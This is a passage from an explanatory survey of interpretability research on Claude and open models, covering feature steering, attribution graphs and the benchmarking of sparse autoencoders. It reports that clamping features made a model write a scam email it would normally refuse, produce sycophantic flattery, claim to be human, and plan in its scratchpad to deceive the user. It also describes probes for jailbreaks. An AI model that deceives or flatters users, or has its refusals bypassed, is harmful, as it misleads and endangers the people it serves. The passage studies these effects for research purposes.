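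Later that week the company put a steered version, "Golden Gate Claude", online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, 2024, *Golden Gate Claude*). Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to play a part or trained it further, and called the intervention "precise" and "surgical". Those words fairly describe the change to the activations, which lies along a single direction, but the effect on the model's behaviour was much broader, since the bridge came up in answers to almost any question.

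The researchers ran a more thorough test on a feature for errors in code. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid function inputs. The researchers then gave the model a correct Python function that adds two numbers, called with 1 and 2, and clamped the feature to 3×. The model made up an error message about Python being unable to add two integers. When they gave it the version with the misspelled variable and clamped the feature to −5×, it answered 3, as if the bug were not there. When they added the symbol that marks where to enter a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the bug, though this last result depended on details of the prompt.

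In another experiment, a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude's normal reply was that the saying is old and well known. With a feature for sycophantic praise at 5×, the model called the user "an unmatched genius" and predicted that the phrase would enter the annals of history. Other features had equally specific effects:

| Feature | Clamped to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
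| Transit infrastructure | 5× | Mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Addition | 5× | Reports that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| Unsafe code | 5× | Writes a C program with a buffer overflow |
| Scam emails | 10× | Writes a scam email after normally refusing |
| AI assistant | −2× | Says it is a person when asked who it is |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternates between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

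These are single examples that the researchers selected, and the steering strength needed varied by feature. The code-error results are the most convincing because amplifying and suppressing the feature had opposite effects, both consistent with its label. Simply disrupting the model might produce a false error message, but it would be unlikely to repair a bug. For seven features that had already steered the model successfully, including those for code errors and sycophantic praise, the researchers also tried difference-in-means vectors made from one or two examples. These vectors worked as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five, but the comparison is weak evidence about vectors made from larger sets of examples.

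Ablation gave better evidence about the model's ordinary operation. The researchers used the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely wrong answer. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers changed the sentence to one about the team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

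The California feature ranked 97th by activation, so looking only at the most active features would have missed most of this. Across this sentence and one about emotions, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. The researchers called the Bryant sentence "somewhat cherry-picked". In some other prompts, the important features were closer to the input or the output and didn't show any intermediate steps.

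### Languages, images and abstract concepts

Many of Claude's features responded to a concept in whatever form it appeared, whereas the one-layer model's features had mostly tracked scripts, formats and words in particular contexts. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, the bridge feature had a higher average activation than any other feature.

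The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Some features are active on almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. Among the remaining features, the bridge feature ranked first for an image of the bridge. A feature for backdoors in software was active on photographs of hidden cameras and of jewellery containing a concealed USB drive. The unsafe-code feature responded to vulnerable programs, to general discussions of vulnerabilities and to images of people bypassing security measures.

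Such examples are hard to explain if a feature is only a pattern of words. However, the researchers searched for them deliberately, and not all features were so general. Features for Python syntax also activated on related languages like Java, but not on distant ones like Haskell. The code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found of a code feature that spanned many programming languages.

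### Common and rare concepts

Larger dictionaries divided some concepts more finely, as they had in the one-layer model. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary became two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. The larger dictionaries also covered concepts that the smaller ones had missed, but still not all concepts. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the 34M dictionary.

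"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined which concepts get a feature, using 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The model processed each concept's name, Claude explained the five features most active on the last token, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The paper then compared the results with how often each name occurred in text resembling the dictionaries' training data.

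The dictionaries almost always had features for common concepts but seldom for rare ones. In each dictionary, a concept's chance of having a feature passed 50 per cent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For 12 million live features, that is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had.

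A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. If one feature stands for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York state, the two together identify New York City. A missing feature is still a problem for a researcher who needs that particular one, because a dangerous concept may be rare. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares the paper's lists of safety-related features for the two dictionaries and finds counterparts in the 34M list for only 7 of 22 features from the 1M list. As a commenter replied, those lists were probably not exhaustive, so some of the other 15 may also have counterparts in the 34M dictionary.

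### Features related to safety

The dictionaries contained features for biological weapons, treacherous turns, hiding one's strength, manipulation and many other things that would be alarming in an AI system's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from the presence of these features. A model can represent lies without being able to lie, or be able to lie without doing so in practice. Any model that has learned from stories about betrayal and killer robots will probably have some way of representing them.

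When the researchers clamped a feature for secrecy to 5×, the model wrote a plan in its reasoning scratchpad to lie to the user and keep a secret. The experiment shows that the feature can produce deceptive text when forced to an extreme value, but not how often Claude would deceive anyone without that intervention. When the researchers asked the unmodified model about itself, some of the most active features concerned ghosts, entrapment and AI that escapes human control. They noted that this could have harmless explanations. For instance, a model might draw on a feature for dangerous AI while explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless.

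One experiment started from a false statement by the unmodified model. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word remains in its input, and Claude replied as if it had. Just before that reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers clamped this feature to 2×, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The result is promising, but it comes from a single prompt, which the researchers used because it reliably produced an untrue reply. They said they had not yet shown that any feature was useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

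### Does the name fit the feature?

Researchers named the bridge feature after the texts that activated it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that this gives a false sense of security, because most of the feature's activations are weak and have little to do with the bridge. It estimates by eye, from a graph in the Anthropic paper, that the name fits fewer than 10 per cent of activations and that the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge.

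The graph came from a test of specificity. Templeton and colleagues sampled about 1,000 activations of the feature and asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each text matched the feature's description, from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text on which the feature was active). Strong activations all matched the description very well, and the scores fell as activations weakened. The Arabic feature in the one-layer model had shown the same pattern. So the critic is right about the facts, even if the 10 per cent is a rough estimate.

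It is less clear how much this matters. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations affect the model most, and a commenter on the critique suggested weighting each activation by its size. If 90 of 100 activations are at 5 per cent of the maximum and 10 are at 80 per cent, the weak ones make up 90 per cent of the count but only 36 per cent of the total activation. Weighting makes the problem smaller, but 36 per cent is still a lot to leave unexplained. Some weak activations are also less random than a low score suggests, since they occur on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges, which the feature's name is too narrow to cover.

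Weak activations matter little for steering, because the experimenter sets the feature far above its usual range, but they are a serious problem for monitoring. An alarm triggered by any activation of the code-error feature would go off constantly, and one with a high threshold would miss some real errors. The clamping experiments cannot show which threshold would work.

The opposite failure, in which a feature does not activate on text it should detect, was harder to measure, and Templeton's group left it for later. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for it in a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features. They gave a language model passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 activated on at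 most half of the new passages, and 23 of those on at most a fifth. Human raters judged the new passages that did not activate a feature to be almost as similar to the originals as real text that did.

Only about 6 per cent of these interpretable features were that unreliable. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had first excluded most of the dictionary, including rare features. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, so bigger dictionaries may include features for rarer concepts, but those features may detect each concept less reliably.

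### Steering with features for social bias

The Golden Gate demonstration left open how well feature steering performs on standard tests. In October 2024, Esin Durmus and other Anthropic researchers published *Evaluating feature steering*, which tested the same procedure on Claude 3 Sonnet using 29 features connected with social bias and political views. They measured general ability with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. For bias, they used BBQ, which measures nine kinds of social bias, and added opinion questions on abortion and immigration.

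Durmus and colleagues (2024) tried steering strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed fairly stable for all 29 features between −5 and 5, and dropped sharply outside that range. The 10× settings that made Claude identify as a bridge and write a scam email are also outside it, although neither of those features was among the 29. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* shows how the replies deteriorated. The model was asked to complete a sentence about a nurse while being steered with a feature for awareness of gender bias. At 5, it used "she" and discussed the history of nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about women in elementary teaching.

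Within the safe range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Setting a feature for multiple perspectives to 5 lowered the age-bias score by 17 per cent and the disability-bias score by 7 per cent without reducing accuracy on BBQ. A feature for neutrality also lowered bias scores, with a slight loss of accuracy.

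Other results were hard to predict from the labels. Raising the gender-bias-awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10 per cent, perhaps because the model's answers focused on gender stereotypes. It also increased the age-bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature is not particularly active on text about age. Steering with the anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature do not reliably predict the effects of steering with it, and that the method might not yet be dependable enough for targeted changes.

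The study does not report a comparison with steering along random directions of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of each side effect comes from the concept and how much from disturbing the model. The researchers did compare steering with written instructions, and found that instructions about one topic also changed answers on others. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16 to 51 per cent depending on which view of abortion they told the model to hold. Some of the apparent imprecision of feature steering may therefore come from associations the model had already learned between political views.

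## Swapping features inside a chain of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude talked about. A feature can also represent an intermediate result that the model works out from one part of a question and uses to answer the rest. The Kobe Bryant experiment gave some evidence of this, since removing the California feature made "Sacramento" less likely, but it did not trace how one feature led to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that tried to trace these steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight production model.

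### A replacement for the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. Its features describe what the model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input. It replaces the MLP's neurons with sparsely active features, so researchers can calculate directly how much one feature contributes to a later one.

Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

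a_ℓ = σ(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. The function σ sets values below a threshold to zero. W_{k→ℓ} holds the directions that features from layer k write into layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error in ŷ, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

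Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the traced path, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders collapsed into features at layer 1. Cross-layer transcoders can also hide real steps, such as the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which appeared only in the single-layer version.

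The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The researchers call a model whose MLPs have been replaced by a transcoder a replacement model. They tested how closely replacement models matched the original using a smaller, 18-layer research model. The best one chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident.

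That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the researchers made two corrections for each prompt. They added the missing error back at every layer and token, and they fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

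### Nodes, edges and pruning

An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model at work on one prompt. It has four kinds of node: active features, input tokens, reconstruction errors and candidate output tokens. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another. For a feature s, it equals the feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the target t:

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

With attention fixed, these effects add up. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, and a feature for the word "state" contributes another 1. The Texas feature then receives 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, and is active if its threshold is below 3.

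Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale the weights entering each node to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If Texas features supply 0.5 of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 0.6 of the input to the output "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from the Texas features to the output would raise their influence to 0.4. The researchers keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then keep the most important edges between them. This removes about nine nodes in ten.

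The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. Features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. For example, Haiku completed twelve different prompts with the word "during", yet no single feature was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues therefore grouped related features by hand into "supernodes". This takes judgement, and a convenient grouping could make a graph look tidier than it is. They did at least choose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions.

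### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" (98 per cent probability). It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for "state", activated a group of Texas features. These responded to various Texan subjects, such as the state's law and government, and were not specific to Dallas or Austin. Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both raised the probability of "Austin", partly through a further group of "say Austin" features. A second route led directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, bypassing the Texas group.

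These findings described the replacement model, so the researchers tested them in Haiku itself by suppressing each group of features, setting them to −2 times their original activation. Suppressing the Dallas features also shut down the Texas features, while the "say a capital" features stayed close to normal. The model still named a capital, but the wrong one, giving Albany a probability of 34 per cent and Sacramento 33 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

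For the swap, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas ones had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from four other prompts:

| City in the other prompt | Features swapped in | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
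|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

### Why a swap is stronger evidence

The swap is stronger evidence than the Golden Gate result, which might have come from any direction that makes bridge-related words more likely, whatever part that direction plays in the model's ordinary operation. If the Texas features are a step towards the answer, replacing them should produce a particular city, and a different one for each replacement. When the researchers replaced them with California features, for example, the model answered "Sacramento". All five predictions were correct. The researchers suppressed the same Texas features each time, so suppressing them cannot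 explain why one replacement produced Atlanta and another Constantinople.

Some of the five results are more convincing than others. The California swap gave the highest probability, but suppressing the Dallas features without adding any California features had already raised Sacramento to 33 per cent. "Constantinople" is much less likely to come up by accident in a sentence about an American state.

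The swap might also work by simple association. The Texas features connect directly to the output "Austin", so the California features may promote "Sacramento" without the model looking up a capital. Association is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the answer stopped being a capital when the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features. But the swap doesn't measure how much of the original 98 per cent came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the model as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The paper itself more carefully states that two-step reasoning exists alongside shortcut reasoning.

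Some of the intermediate measurements are weaker tests than they appear. To intervene on a cross-layer feature, Lindsey and colleagues calculate altered MLP outputs for a range of layers and hold them fixed. Within that range, the direct effects on other features must agree with the graph because both are calculated with the same arithmetic. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output, which could disagree with the graph.

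A second set of swaps tested whether features work across languages. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", both taken from English prompts, the model gave a word for "little" or "tiny" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the word for "cold" in all three languages. Features that only promoted English words could not have produced the French and Chinese answers.

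### The same question in open models

Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs in May 2025, and according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, several groups have since built their own versions for open models. *ADAG* (2026) automated the grouping of features and tested the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer from "Austin" to the intermediate step, "Texas", at 93.4 per cent. Steering a "Dallas Texas" group had less effect, with "Austin" remaining the top answer at 52.7 per cent, and steering many other groups had little effect.

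*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested where such a step takes place in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that asked for the capital of the country containing a given city. The prompts covered 1,038 cities in 25 countries. Replacing the whole activation at the city's last token with one from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82 to 84 per cent of prompts at layers 4 to 12, but never worked by layer 24. Replacing the activation at the prompt's last token had almost no effect up to layer 20 and always worked at layer 24. The information had evidently moved from the city to the end of the prompt by layer 24.

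Copying a whole activation transfers everything the model has computed about the other city, so it shows where the step happens but doesn't isolate the country. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) swapped only the direction for the state or country in Gemma 3 4B. This redirected 92 to 98 per cent of answers when applied at the city.

### Planning a rhyme

In the other well-known example, Haiku completed a couplet. Its most likely continuation of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

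When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the most likely line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself. The researchers then suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit", added a feature for "green" and sampled the second line 500 times. "Green" came last in 73 per cent of the samples, although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Steering at any other token had no such effect. A change at one token affected a word that the model had yet to reach, whereas in the bridge experiment the researchers clamped the feature at every token.

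In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. One of the lines listed as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the animal's meaning as well as the word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan.

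### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. These cases show that Haiku can use intermediate steps, but not how often it does. Anthropic estimated that reading a graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

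One cause of failure is reconstruction error, which appears in the graph as error nodes. These nodes affect others, but the graph doesn't show what they represent or where they came from. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but could not trace what had activated them.

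Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph correctly traces the answer "B" to a feature active on option B, but it doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945, because that happens in the attention patterns.

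The replacement model can also work differently from the original. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. This is good evidence that the graphs are useful for generating hypotheses. But when the researchers perturbed both models in the same way, the results were fairly similar one layer later and diverged increasingly after that, so long chains of features are less trustworthy than short ones.

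As in the clamping experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, the interventions had to be so strong that they put the model outside its usual range. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the answer, so the researchers used negative values, as low as −15 times the original activation in one poem experiment. The synonym swap used 6 times the normal activation and started to work only at about 4 times. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to overcompensate because each intervention captures only part of the mechanism. That would fit with Haiku having several routes to "Austin".

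## Testing dictionaries against simpler ways to steer and detect

The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that intervening on features can change what a model does, but left open whether a simpler method would work as well. Training a dictionary is expensive, while a difference-in-means vector needs a few dozen labelled texts. Templeton's group had compared features with these vectors only on a small scale. In the first three months of 2025, three studies compared dictionaries with simpler methods on scored tasks, and the dictionaries did badly in all three.

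### Steering towards 500 concepts

In January, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) released *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and detection. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for the features of a public Gemma Scope dictionary, so every concept had a feature meant to represent it. Methods that needed labelled data used 144 training examples per concept. Half were responses containing the concept, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and half were Gemma's ordinary responses.

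To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept while trying to make it bring the concept into its replies. A judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three things: how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a reply that mentions nothing but the concept scores 0. For each concept and steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

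For detection, each method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, some of which used a related word in a different sense. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
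| LoReFT (finetuning) | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA (finetuning) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For prompting, the researchers had another model write an instruction to include the concept, then put it before the user's request. LoRA trains small additions to a model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu's group introduced, learns a single direction that detects the concept and, when added to the activations, makes the example responses more likely.

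The lowest score above zero is 1, for ratings of 1, 1 and 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one steered reply in six scored above zero. Difference-in-means vectors did slightly better than SAE features on average, winning 58.7 per cent of the head-to-head comparisons when ties count as half a win. Both scored far below prompting, which averaged about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one.

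The table also shows that good detection does not guarantee good steering, since the linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. When the researchers used the labelled examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The detection task was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The later work on neurons as steering vectors found that neurons were good at steering but weaker at detection.

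Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were partly to blame. Neuronpedia's labels were generated automatically, by a process that often describes a feature by particular tokens and misses more abstract concepts. A feature with a wrong label can fail the test even if it behaves as it normally does. That would be a fault in the labelling, but it will still affect anyone who relies on labels to choose features.

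### Probes built from features

AxBench tested one feature per concept, but a concept may be spread over several. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested classifiers built from up to 128 features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The main results come from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

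When many methods are compared on many tasks, some SAE probe will score best by luck. To guard against this, the researchers chose methods as a practitioner would have to, before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

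Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do better in harder conditions, where a small set of meaningful features might keep a classifier from fitting noise. They tested the probes with as few as two training examples, with classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95, and with up to half the training labels wrong. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

The probes also tended to do worse than plain logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Some features with clear labels therefore don't work across languages, although Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature worked in many.

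An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Its probes used every token of a text, whereas Kantamneni's group had used only the last one. When Kantamneni's group switched to all tokens, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then let the baseline use all tokens too, with a probe that learns which ones to attend to, and the win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared during the project once the researchers had worked hard enough on a baseline.

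Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreak. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, and SAE probes did worse. The team said it would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of this result and parallel work.

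Researchers disagree about how much these experiments count against dictionaries. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind post that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalise. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which may be false however good the dictionary is. A commenter added that an SAE loses some of the information in an activation, so a probe on its features starts at a disadvantage. Kantamneni's group similarly conceded of their own study that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

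A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small shortfall would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the dictionary had failed to find the right concept, or that harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model. The probing result was only one of several reasons for the team's decision. Other attempts to use SAEs had failed, including attempts to make a model forget knowledge, and the few successes either seemed contrived or were about discovery. These are fair reasons for a team to change its priorities. Marks's objection still holds for the question of whether features are real parts of a model's computation, because a probe's success or failure doesn't show whether the model uses the concept.

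### Choosing features by their effects

The main reply to AxBench on steering was that it had used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly promote something in the output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also on this list.

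To get the output score, they gave the model the neutral text "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They then looked at whichever listed token ranked highest among the model's predictions:

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without it

Here r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. If amplifying a feature makes "hair" the most likely next word, raising its probability from almost zero to 80 per cent, the score is about 0.8. The test requires only one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

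Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers, those with high output scores were mostly in late layers, and few features scored high on both. One early feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on the subject of the text, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A late feature with a low input score and a high output score made the model describe a girl's messy hair in fluent sentences. Even features that scored high on both could miss their target, as when a feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

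Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model, averaging only over features whose output score passed a threshold. They took the scores for other methods from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
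| SAE features in the rerun, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features in the rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement they report is correct relative to AxBench's figures. But their unfiltered features already scored well above those figures, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or the judge model was inconsistent. The filter accounts for about 70 per cent of the total gain at layer 20 and only a quarter at layer 31.

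The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the filtered average leaves out the concepts whose features steer badly, while the averages for difference in means and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. In a separate sample of features, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent. Researchers can use the output score to identify features that are likely to fail, but it does not provide better features for those concepts.

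In the second reply, from May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels altogether. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and used this to predict the post's tags. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag on each site. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature on 20 replies, where AxBench had used five. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that it applied one strength to every feature.

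At several of the sites, the selected features steered the larger Gemma 2 model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse overall than prompting. Most of the gap with prompting disappeared when the researchers looked only at the rating for including the concept. The features brought in the right concept but damaged the rest of the reply more than prompting did. For instance, a request for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school produced names for one about dinosaurs. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a public dictionary.

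Part of their improvement probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand. Better feature selection also helped, because the selected features steered better than random ones even under their original labels. Removing the output score from the procedure made little difference, so matching features to well-labelled texts was apparently enough to find many that also had the right effect. This is a more optimistic result than Arad's group would have predicted.

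*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) found that, across several steering methods and tasks, picking the features most correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so selecting only the highest-scoring features may leave out similar ones that are also useful. The likely cause is feature splitting, which had already complicated ablation in the one-layer model.

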